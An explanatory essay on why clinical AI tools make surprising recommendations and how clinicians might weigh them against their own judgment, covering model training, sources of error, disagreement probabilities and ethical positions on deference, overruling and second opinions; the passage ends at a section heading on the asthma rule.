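# Surprising recommendations from clinical AI and how clinicians should respond to them

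## Surprising recommendations and the systems that make them

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses patient information, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a doctor's notes, to estimate a risk, make a diagnosis or suggest a treatment. The output is usually roughly what the clinician expected, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose a radiologist reads the chest scan of a 58-year-old woman with a cough and finds nothing wrong. The department's software then marks a spot beside the left lung's main vessels and gives a 71% probability of cancer. The radiologist looks again and sees only an ordinary blood vessel. A biopsy could injure a healthy woman, but reporting the scan as normal could leave a tumour to grow. The sensible choice depends on why the software marked the spot, which the screen doesn't show.

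From here on, a surprising recommendation means an AI output, right or wrong, that conflicts with what a competent clinician expected for that patient. A disagreement means that the output differs from the clinician's own judgment about the diagnosis or what to do. The two mostly overlap, but a warning about a patient nobody has examined yet can be surprising without contradicting anyone.

Surprises are also much of the reason to have the software, since a tool that always agreed with its user would add little. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians valued novel insights that fitted the individual patient, but reported little legal or organisational support for responding to uncertain or wrong outputs. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter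 and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations in which British clinicians used a simulated AI tool with actors as patients. Both groups worried about what happens when tool and clinician disagree.

### How a clinical model is made

Lawton and colleagues recount that the decision-support systems of the 1980s and 1990s ran on if-then rules supplied by experts. If such a system gave odd advice, someone could in principle find the rule responsible. Developers fit most current systems to data instead, so these systems have no such rules to consult.

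The developers collect records of past patients. Each record supplies an input x (the pixels of a scan, say, or a set of laboratory values) and a target y, which is the later outcome or the expert's label that the model should reproduce. The model is a function f containing adjustable numbers, θ, from a handful in a simple score to billions in a large neural network. Training looks for the values of θ that make the average error over n past patients as small as possible:

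minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L measures how far the output for patient i is from the recorded answer. A computer runs past cases through the function, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then freeze the numbers and apply the function to new patients.

Because nobody has to specify which features of the input matter, a model can use ones that clinicians can't see. EchoNext, a model from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. It is trained to predict findings from the same patient's echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart's valves and chambers. Pierre Elias, who led the work, recalls in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* that medical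 schools taught that an ECG cannot reveal structural heart disease. But *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* describes how the strain from a narrowed or leaking valve alters the size of the chambers and the path of the electrical signal. Those changes leave signs across the ECG waveform that human readers cannot pick out. The fitting procedure could find them using ECGs and ultrasound results from 230,000 patients, without anyone knowing what to look for.

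The procedure can also reduce the error by using anything in the input that correlates with the target, whether that is a sign of disease or a quirk of how one hospital takes its images.

### Four kinds of system

A risk score estimates the chance of an event such as death or transfer to intensive care. Clinicians may be surprised by a high score for a patient who looks well or a low score for one who looks ill, and the score usually doesn't indicate a diagnosis or treatment. The CONCERN Early Warning System recalculates its score every hour from the way nurses document their work, including how often and when they assess a patient. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, in a trial with more than 60,000 patients, published in April 2025, the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods and cut the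 risk of death by over 35%. The score can rise because a nurse keeps going back to check on a patient, so a physician who opens the chart to see why it rose may find normal blood pressure and a normal pulse.

Image and tracing classifiers, such as EchoNext, typically surprise clinicians with a finding that they cannot see in the picture or signal themselves. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* reports that, in a comparison on 3,200 ECGs, the model identified 77% of structural heart disease and unaided cardiologists identified 64%. Cardiologists who had the AI's help reached only 69%, which suggests that they set aside some correct flags. The hospital also describes a 45-year-old man who came to the emergency department short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and the staff treated him for asthma and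 discharged him. EchoNext rated his ECG as high risk, an echocardiogram then showed advanced disease of the heart muscle, and he received a transplant six months after that diagnosis. The echocardiogram supported the model's rating, but this is a single case, published because it was remarkable, and the hospital has invested in the company that Elias founded to sell the tool.

A learned treatment policy recommends an action. Its developers usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which they assign points to good and bad results and have a computer search past records for the choices that should earn the most points over time. Researchers applied the method to sepsis in 2018 with a system called the AI Clinician, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, have used it for steroid doses.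 Such a policy can surprise a physician by recommending a drug or a time of treatment that the physician would not have chosen, even when the diagnosis is not in dispute. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examine a 2025 example called OVISS, which recommends when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. The policy departed significantly from what clinicians did. Its developers projected that following it would lower the odds of death by 19%. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule, because no physician had yet treated patients by this one.

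Large language models produce text in response to text, so their surprising recommendations have no fixed form. One alert may question a diagnosis, and the next may flag a prescription or a missing test. AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, checked the notes of clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, took for a cold. A yellow box advised checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, which led to a diagnosis of a congenital heart defect.

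A reviewed sample is more informative than that one story, which had a good ending. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert panel's review of 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The panel rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Adjudication means deciding afterwards who was right, based on an expert panel's judgment or the patient's outcome.

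### Five sources of surprise

In many disagreements, the clinician and the algorithm have different information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) models this with an expert who observes both X and U and an algorithm that receives only X. In an emergency department, U might be a patient's grey colour or something a relative mentioned in the corridor. OVISS describes each patient by 14 current measurements and leaves out antibiotics and culture results, so two patients with the same 14 values get the same advice even if one of them received antibiotics hours late. Such gaps help to explain a result in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), where people did worse than algorithms on average but better on particular cases that the researchers could identify in advance. The computer can also have more information, as when it goes through years of records that a physician has ten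 minutes to skim. The Kenyan infant is a borderline example, since the alert rested on a heart rate in the clinic's own notes, which Njeri had but had not recognised as significant.

A model may also be trained to pursue a different goal from the physician's. "The target is half the story," *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns readers of AI studies, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* observes that developers often train models on stand-ins that are easy to label but only loosely related to what patients care about. In OVISS, a death cost 20 points and each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, another blood-pressure drug, earned one point. Murray and colleagues point out that such small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, 21 reductions would be enough. A physician whose overriding aim is survival could therefore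 disagree with that policy even if the physician and the model had both assessed the patient correctly.

A model's output can also fail to match the physician's question in a less obvious way, when the physician wants to know how likely a patient is to have a disease and the score only ranks patients. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) externally validated EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released relative of EchoNext, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals or periods that supplied none of its training data. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For structural heart disease as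 a whole, EchoNext-Mini reached 0.790, a modest drop from 0.820 on its own test set. The scores for individual conditions ranked patients usefully but greatly overstated their risk, even on the developers' own data. For fluid around the heart, the average predicted probability was 39% but only 0.6% of the patients had it, so a cardiologist who took the scores literally would find the result surprising for nearly every patient.

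Sometimes the model has detected a real pattern that medicine has not yet described or that the clinician never learned. The man with the failing heart is a clear example. In such cases, the clinician's surprise reflects a limit of current knowledge and is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

A surprising recommendation can also come from a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical link to it. From outside, the two cases look the same. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a model trained on their photographs can learn to associate rulers with cancer. Another source of error is confounding by treatment, in which sick patients look low-risk in the records because they were treated well. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively that few died.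 Patterns in staff behaviour can still be useful. CONCERN's signal comes from nurses' worry, and is presumably reliable only while extra visits reflect that worry. A hospital that ordered hourly checks on every patient could weaken the signal.

Finally, the input may be wrong. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that early warning scores rely on laboratory values and vital signs that staff often record late or inconsistently. The Boston data contained no atrial rate, one of the measurements EchoNext-Mini expects, so Otabor and colleagues followed the developers' specification and entered zero for everyone. They also excluded tracings on which the electrodes had been swapped, but a busy ward has no such filter unless somebody builds one. A language model's output can also change with the wording of a request and the order of the facts in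 it. Language models can also invent things, as Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) note in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* when reviewing earlier work.

### Opacity, explanations and automation bias

An alert can look the same to a physician whether it reflects a newly discovered sign of disease or a mistyped heart rate. A model is opaque when its user cannot see how it got from its input to its output. A biomedical scientist interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* described a laboratory system that flagged an odd pattern in a patient's red blood cells, possibly an early sign of a rare anaemia, without giving a reason. The staff investigated by hand and were left "unsure how much to trust its recommendation." *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* states that clinicians may be unable to tell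 whether an output reflects clinically relevant reasoning or a spurious correlation.

The two remedies, intelligible models and explanations, are quite different. An intelligible model has learned rules or curves that people can read and edit directly, so they can find an odd rule about asthma. An explanation describes, often after the fact, which inputs led a model to its output. One common method, SHAP, gives each input a number for its influence on the result. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that such an explanation may not faithfully represent the computation and is itself another output to check. Even a faithful explanation has limits. If one showed that the radiologist's software had relied on the pixels around the marked spot, the radiologist could rule out a stray label in the corner of the image as the cause, but still wouldn't know from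 the explanation whether the spot was a tumour or a vessel.

Clinicians also seem to consult explanations selectively. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, expected to open the explanation if the predicted risk conflicted with their own impression, but probably not otherwise. This is reasonable when time is short, but it does not help with false confirmation, where the clinician and the AI agree and are both wrong.

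When a physician and the system disagree, the physician may defer to the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led the user to reject it. Greengrass separates errors of commission, in which a clinician abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that opacity may make the bias worse, partly because a system that nobody can question may seem more objective than it is. Researchers can measure a model without this influence by running a silent trial, in which the model processes data from live patients but its output is hidden from those who treat them. Elias's team ran a silent trial of EchoNext on nearly 85,000 people.

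Whether a system makes a surprising recommendation also depends partly on luck. *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* discusses risk models that perform about equally well overall but give the same person different risks. If the radiologist's hospital had bought a rival product with the same published accuracy, the scan might have had no mark on it.

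## Who is likely to be right when physician and AI disagree

A product's published accuracy cannot establish whether the software or the radiologist is right about a single scan, but it helps estimate how often the software is right across all the cases where they disagree. That proportion is usually lower than the published accuracy, sometimes much lower, and it depends on facts that an alert doesn't display.

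### The odds in a disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right and c the share that the clinician gets right. When their answers differ, exactly one of them is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the clinician makes a mistake by the AI neither more nor less likely. Then the AI alone is right with probability a(1 − c), and the clinician alone is right with probability c(1 − a). The AI's share of the disagreements is

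P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the clinician is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, there will be 95 in which only the AI is right and 45 in which only the clinician is. The AI is therefore right in 95 of 140 disagreements, or 68%. This is lower than its overall accuracy of 95% because most of the cases it gets right are the 855 that the clinician also gets right.

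Counts from a real comparison are similar. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 379 of these they switched to the AI's answer and were correct, so the AI was right in at least 76% of disagreements. In 33 they rejected its answer and were correct. In another 71 they rejected its answer and were wrong. The AI may or may not have been right in those 71, so it was right in at most 90% of disagreements. The two-answer formula does not account for cases where both the physician and the AI are wrong, which can happen when there are several possible diagnoses.

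The relevant value of a is the AI's accuracy in patients like the one being treated. Suppose that accuracy falls to 70% in people with scars from earlier lung surgery, because the training data contained few of them, while the clinician's remains at 90%. In 1,000 such patients, the AI alone is right in 70 cases and the clinician alone in 270, so the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 68% to 21%. The alert would look the same as before, so a clinician who relied on the headline accuracy would favour the AI when the odds were almost four to one against it.

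The clinician's and the AI's errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. If q is the share of cases that both get wrong, the AI alone is right in 1 − c − q of cases and the clinician alone in 1 − a − q. With the original accuracies, independent errors would make q only 0.5%. If q is 4% instead, the AI alone is right in 6% of cases and the clinician alone in 1%, so the AI is right in 86% of disagreements. Because q is subtracted equally from both shares, it can't change which is larger. On a two-way question, the AI is therefore right in most disagreements whenever a is greater than c for the patients concerned, however correlated the errors are.

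Some evidence suggests that clinicians and AI struggle with the same cases. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, language models graded written descriptions of patients on a scale of general health that anaesthetists use before surgery. The models' grades differed from the clinicians' most common grade mainly on descriptions that the clinicians had also disagreed about. The comparison had no independent right answer, so it indicates that both find the same cases difficult but can't establish how often they make the same mistake.

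Errors shared by the clinician and the AI are easy to miss because neither contradicts the other. If their errors are independent, they agree on 860 of the 1,000 cases and are both wrong in 5 of them, a false confirmation rate of 0.6%. If both are wrong in 4% of all cases, they agree on 930 and are both wrong in 40 of them, or 4.3%. This correlation raises the share of disagreements in which the AI is right from 68% to 86%, but it also makes agreement about seven times as likely to be mistaken. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would see the improvement and miss the 40 shared errors.

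### Acting on a flag that is probably wrong

A single accuracy figure also combines missed disease with false alarms, which have very different consequences. Separating them is helpful in a screening programme, where few people are ill. Suppose 1% of those screened have the disease. The physician has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning 80% of the sick get a positive reading, and a specificity of 95%, meaning 95% of the healthy get a negative one. The AI has 90% for both. Assume also that the physician's errors and the AI's are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

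Of 10,000 people screened, 100 are ill. The physician misses 20 of them, and the AI flags 18 of those 20. The physician also correctly clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people, and the AI wrongly flags about 940 of those. Of the roughly 958 people the physician clears and the AI flags, 18 (1.9%) have the disease, so the physician is right to think that such a person is probably healthy.

When the physician suspects disease and the AI doesn't, 8 of about 454 people are ill, or 1.8%, which is nearly the same share as in the reverse case. Whoever gives the negative reading is right about 98% of the time because the disease is rare. Pooling the two kinds of disagreement would put the AI's success rate at 33%, although it is right about 2% of the time when only it suspects disease and about 98% of the time when only the physician does.

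A chance of 1.9% may still be too high to ignore. Let H be the harm of acting on someone who turns out to be healthy, and B the benefit of acting on someone who is ill. If the probability of disease is p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It is worth acting when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

A repeat scan takes an afternoon and causes some worry and perhaps a small dose of radiation. If the benefit of finding the disease early is 200 times that harm, the scan is justified when the chance of disease is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The physician's negative reading on its own leaves a 0.2% chance, which is too low, but the AI's flag raises it to 1.9%, which is enough. It is not enough for surgery if the harm of a needless operation is a tenth of the benefit of a needed one, because the threshold is then 1/11, or about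 9%. These ratios are invented, but whatever the action, a 1.9% chance of disease justifies it only if its benefit to the sick is more than about 52 times its harm to the healthy.

If the repeat scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, a positive result would raise the chance of disease from 1.9% to about 26%. That could justify a biopsy, which would have been hard to defend based on the flag alone.

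The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical patient in Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a 68-year-old with symptoms that could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's AI system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. The physician may well be right about the cause, but sending the patient home could still be the wrong decision if a short admission with cardiac tests is a minor burden compared with a missed heart attack. Much of the argument about disagreement concerns whose diagnosis to believe, but a physician also has to decide how to act given the consequences of being wrong.

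### Deferring to the AI

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) sorts existing proposals into three groups: deference to the AI, overruling by the clinician, and a second human opinion. Its main example of deference is a 2021 article by Bjerring and Busch, which argues that a practitioner who honours her duty to follow the evidence "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". Bjerring and Busch are uneasy about this conclusion because they think such a practitioner would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also allow that a clinician's practical know-how may sometimes excuse departing from the AI's advice, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that the clinician must still justify doing so.

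The argument for a duty to defer to AI rests mostly on the word "superior". If the AI is more accurate than the clinician for patients of this kind, then on a question with two possible answers it is right in most disagreements, and someone who knows nothing else about the case should believe it. If its accuracy has dropped to 70% for these patients, a clinician who defers to it will be wrong in 79% of disagreements. The supposed duty therefore depends on comparing the AI's accuracy with the clinician's, which the clinician often can't do at the bedside.

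Grote and Berens, whom Pozzi and colleagues also place in the deference group, recognized this problem in 2020. They imagine a clinician who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease while an algorithm reports a different disease with similar confidence. The two figures may not be comparable, since neural networks are often overconfident and people's stated confidence can also differ from the true probability. If both figures were accurate, the clinician would have a clear rule for choosing. As it is, she has no clear way to choose, because some philosophers hold that disagreement with an equally competent peer should reduce her confidence, while others hold that she may reasonably keep her own view.

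Grote and Berens write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice, especially for a novice", given that the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues quote this reason but omit the qualification about novices. Grote and Berens add that the clinician can't currently assess how reliable an opaque and overconfident algorithm is, so a decision to defer "lacks proper epistemic support". They also worry that deferring could encourage defensive medicine, because it gives the clinician a ready justification if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Their argument reads more as an account of why clinicians will be tempted to defer than as a recommendation to do so.

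In August 2026, *JAMA* published a more confident argument by Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI working alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians, whether or not they use AI. According to the paper, language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five such tasks, including taking a history and listing possible diagnoses. It adds that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, pairing the two gives worse results than using AI alone. Emanuel also thinks doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI recommendations (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

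Whether this is true depends on how often the clinician's overrides are right. In the earlier example, the AI is right 95% of the time and the clinician 90%, with independent errors. If she keeps her own answer in some of the disagreements and has no skill at picking which, each override is right only 32% of the time, and the pair's accuracy falls below 95%. To do better than the AI alone, her overrides must be right more than half the time. She could achieve that if she recognised the patients for whom the AI is less accurate, or had seen something that the AI had not. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians override that selectively. The ear study offers Emanuel some support, since clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were correct in only 33 of 104 cases.

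The value of a also depends on what counts as "right". The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* argument score separate steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. He notes that in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure, the main outcome. An AI could therefore have a high a on an examination and a lower a on what matters to the patient. This weakens the case for making deference the default, though it doesn't show that physicians would do better.

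### Relying on a track record

People who think the worry about opaque AI is overblown often cite London's 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, which weighed accuracy against explainability. They reason that a system that has proved accurate deserves some trust from physicians, even if nobody understands how it works. Medicine already has rules for drugs whose effects are often known only as correlations, and it tolerates considerable side effects from them.

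Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view that they call computational reliabilism. Like Greengrass, they doubt that an explanation necessarily represents what the model did. For example, a program that draws a heat map over a skin photograph may itself be opaque, so checking it raises the same difficulty. They conclude that trust in an algorithm has to rest on outside evidence that it is reliable.

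They argue that justified belief in a reliable system's result is "necessary but not sufficient" for a physician to act on it, because questions of responsibility and of the patient's own choices remain. Similarly, the threshold depends on H and B, which even a perfectly reliable estimate of p doesn't settle.

Kempt and Nagel object that appealing to a track record is a global argument, which does not apply to the specific case in dispute. The fall from 68% to 21% shows how serious this problem can be. But a track record can be more specific than the one they have in mind. A hospital could record disagreements between physicians and the AI about lung scans, find out later who was right, and keep separate counts for patients with surgical scars. It could then estimate directly how likely each side is to be right when they disagree, without a formula or an assumption about independence. The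 record would still describe a group rather than one patient, but so does nearly all the evidence physicians use. A small hospital, however, may need years to collect enough disagreements of one kind.

### Overruling the AI

The opposing view is that a human should have the last word. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, as saying "physicians have to be in the loop". Pozzi and colleagues find similar requirements in World Health Organization guidance and the European Union's AI Act, among other documents. These require, as a legal and institutional safeguard, that a person be able to override the system, but they don't specify when to do so. Pozzi and colleagues accept that none of this requires overriding the system in every disagreement.

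A clinician who always overrules the AI when they disagree is right 90% of the time, the same as she would be without the software. She keeps the 45 cases in 1,000 that only she gets right but loses the 95 that only the AI gets right. In the subgroup where the AI's accuracy is 70%, always overruling it is the better policy, because she is right in 79% of disagreements. The power to override is valuable because of cases like these, but it does not help her recognize them.

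Clinicians often expect to know by intuition whether they or the AI is right. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out disease of the heart's arteries. Five of the cardiologists and nine of the patients wanted a professional to check every output and to be able to overrule it. One cardiologist said that a gut feeling that something was wrong "would always overrule the system". Cardiologists also said they would trust the algorithm when it confirmed their intuition, and some saw no need for it when they were already certain of a patient's risk.

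Drogt and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Doctors have often regarded coronary disease as a male condition, so a confident intuition about a woman with chest pain may itself need checking. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021 and were about a tool the participants were not yet using, so they show what people expected to do.

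The direction of the override matters more than the interviewees' general statements suggest. If ARGUS rates a patient as low-risk and the cardiologist wrongly orders a scan anyway, the patient has one unnecessary scan. The threshold for ordering a scan is low, so even vague unease might raise the probability of disease enough to justify one. A cardiologist who dismisses a high-risk rating because of the same vague unease takes a much larger risk and needs a correspondingly better reason.

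Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of unjustified overrides with an accident at Alton Towers, a theme park in Britain, where someone overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They concede that there are few documented examples involving medical AI and that researchers have hardly studied the question. A rollercoaster's safety system also performs a much simpler task than a diagnostic model, so the accident is weak evidence about overriding AI in hospitals.

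### Asking a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose using AI to check a physician's diagnosis but not to settle disagreements. Under their "rule of disagreement", a physician reaches a diagnosis and then compares it with the AI's. If the two match, no further step is necessary. If they conflict, the physician must ask another physician.

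Kempt and Nagel's reason has more to do with responsibility than with accuracy. Two physicians who disagree can each explain how they weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other or both may decide that they need another test. An AI can't take part in this exchange. They think methods that show which inputs mattered do not solve this, because the physician has to supply her own assumptions to turn that information into a reason. They compare the AI to a respected colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first physician should not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because nobody would be left to answer for it.

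The rule also does well on accuracy if the second physician is independent. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whatever the first physician and the AI have concluded. On a two-way question her answer decides the dispute, so the hospital gets 90% of its disagreements right, compared with 68% if it defers to the AI. This advantage depends heavily on her independence. If she instead repeats half of the first physician's errors and is right in 90% of the cases that the first physician got right, she settles only 63% of disagreements correctly, slightly worse than deferring to the AI. (If her overall accuracy stayed at 90%, the figure would be 64%.) Deferring to the AI is more accurate if she repeats more than about 43% of the first physician's errors.

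The table shows the number of correct decisions in 1,000 cases, including cases where the physician and AI agree. The first physician is right 90% of the time throughout.

| Rule for disagreements | AI 95% accurate, independent errors | AI 95% accurate, both wrong in 4% of cases | AI 70% accurate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first physician's answer | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Defer to the AI | 950 | 950 | 700 |
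| Ask an independent second physician | 981 | 953 | 936 |
| Ask a second physician who repeats half of the first one's errors | 943 | 929 | 908 |

Deferring to the AI is slightly better than getting a poor second opinion when the AI is good, but far worse when the AI is bad. So when a physician doesn't know whether the AI is weak for this patient, asking a colleague protects against the worst case, apart from any gain in average accuracy. This may be the best argument for Kempt and Nagel's rule, though they do not make it.

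But the benefit shrinks when errors are correlated. In the middle column, the hospital asks for 70 second opinions and gets only three more decisions right than it would by deferring. The 90% figure is probably optimistic too. If disagreements cluster in the cases that divide clinicians, as they did for the anaesthetists' grades, the second physician will be less accurate on them than usual.

*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) criticizes the other half of the rule, which treats agreement as confirmation. Physician and AI may reach the same answer for unrelated reasons, or by coincidence, and the physician cannot question the AI to find out. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. If so, the rule would require another physician whether or not the AI agreed, and the software would slow diagnosis. They consider this a possible reason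 to reject the rule.

The numbers only partly support them. If the physician and AI err independently, a hospital that deferred to the AI would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 45 of them in disagreements. Checking all 860 agreements to find the other 5 would be a poor use of physicians' time. If both are wrong in 4% of cases, the hospital would still make 50 errors, but 40 would be in agreements, and reviewing only disagreements would miss them. How many agreements are worth checking therefore depends on how often both are wrong, which a hospital could estimate by reviewing a random sample of agreements.

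This also depends on whether the physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel foresee that physicians will look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. Agreement would then be more common but weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, since a physician who copies the AI's diagnosis can't catch its errors. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. By the same logic, the second physician should read the scan before hearing the first one's opinion.

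Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule assumes a second physician is available. Where there are no doctors at all, they think the need for care outweighs their concern about responsibility.

### Disagreements that accuracy cannot settle

Pozzi and colleagues argue that many clinical disagreements, unlike those discussed so far, are not about who is correct on a fact. They illustrate this with a case written with the help of clinicians. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), but it is small and in a minor artery. Mortality from an untreated embolism can be as high as 30%. However, clots this small may not always need treatment, and anticoagulants, the drugs that stop clots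 from growing, can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines give no definite answer on whether to treat.

In an imaginary case, an AI system called PE-TER and an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, agree about a patient's clot but not about how to treat it. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, while Dr Parker prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Pozzi and colleagues identify three possible sources of the conflict, and each calls for a different response.

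Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence. PE-TER might rely mainly on the scan, while Parker can see that the patient is stable and alert. In the article, PE-TER also compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, which is a strange comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If that is why they disagree, Parker can check what information the system received and discount its advice accordingly.

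They may instead weigh the same evidence differently. Suppose both estimate a 5% chance that the clot would do serious harm if left alone. If the harm of needless treatment is a thirtieth of the benefit of needed treatment, as it might be for an average patient, the action threshold is 3%, so treatment is the better choice, as PE-TER recommends. For someone who has bled before, Parker might put the harm at a tenth of the benefit, which raises the threshold to 9% and makes monitoring the better choice. (These figures are invented; the article gives none.) Neither has made a diagnostic error, so knowing that PE-TER is 95% accurate would not help, and Parker needs a better estimate of this patient's risk of bleeding.

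The physician and the AI may instead disagree about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against a haemorrhage. The patient in the article has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about taking them again. That worry is relevant to which risk the patient would prefer to take, though not to whether the clot is dangerous.

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three standard proposals handle disagreement badly. Deferring to PE-TER gives it an authority that its narrow view of the patient doesn't support. Overruling it, if that means ignoring the recommendation, discards information that might have made Parker reconsider. Consulting a second physician takes time when treatment must be prompt, and might produce yet another option. They would rather Parker treat the disagreement as a reason to think again, perhaps settling on a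 short course of anticoagulants, which has a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. Because the sources of disagreement vary so much, they conclude that no standard protocol should cover all of them.

The account of the problem is convincing, but the suggested compromise needs more defence than it gets. A short course of anticoagulant exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding without benefit if the clot is harmless, and may be too little if it is dangerous. It is the best choice only for some range of probabilities and harms, and being a midpoint between two recommendations doesn't show that it suits this patient. The lack of a universal protocol also doesn't rule out narrower ones. A hospital could reasonably require a repeat scan whenever its software flags a lung that a radiologist has cleared, and leave the choice of anticoagulant to discussion.

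In a survey reported in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order further investigations if an AI contradicted their judgment about coronary disease. Seeking a second opinion or a colleague's advice was another common answer, and a few would do nothing more. These are stated intentions, but they fit the screening example, where an inexpensive test was worth doing even though the AI was probably wrong. A further test would help Dr Parker less, who already has the scan and has little time.

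Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether Parker should tell the patient that the system recommended something else, noting that agreement among experts tends to increase patients' trust. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* cautions that patients cannot reasonably decide between a physician and a machine when they are not equipped to assess either. Parker's patient wouldn't have to, because Parker could explain that treatment lowers the risk from the clot and raises the risk of bleeding, and ask which of the two risks the patient fears more.

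## Misleading patterns in the records of treated patients

A model can reproduce past outcomes almost perfectly and still give dangerous advice, because hospital records describe patients whom doctors have treated. Doctors give the most care to the patients who worry them most. If the care works, those patients do well, and a model trained on their records rates similar patients as low-risk. The best-known example of this confounding by treatment comes from a pneumonia project in the 1990s.

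### The asthma rule

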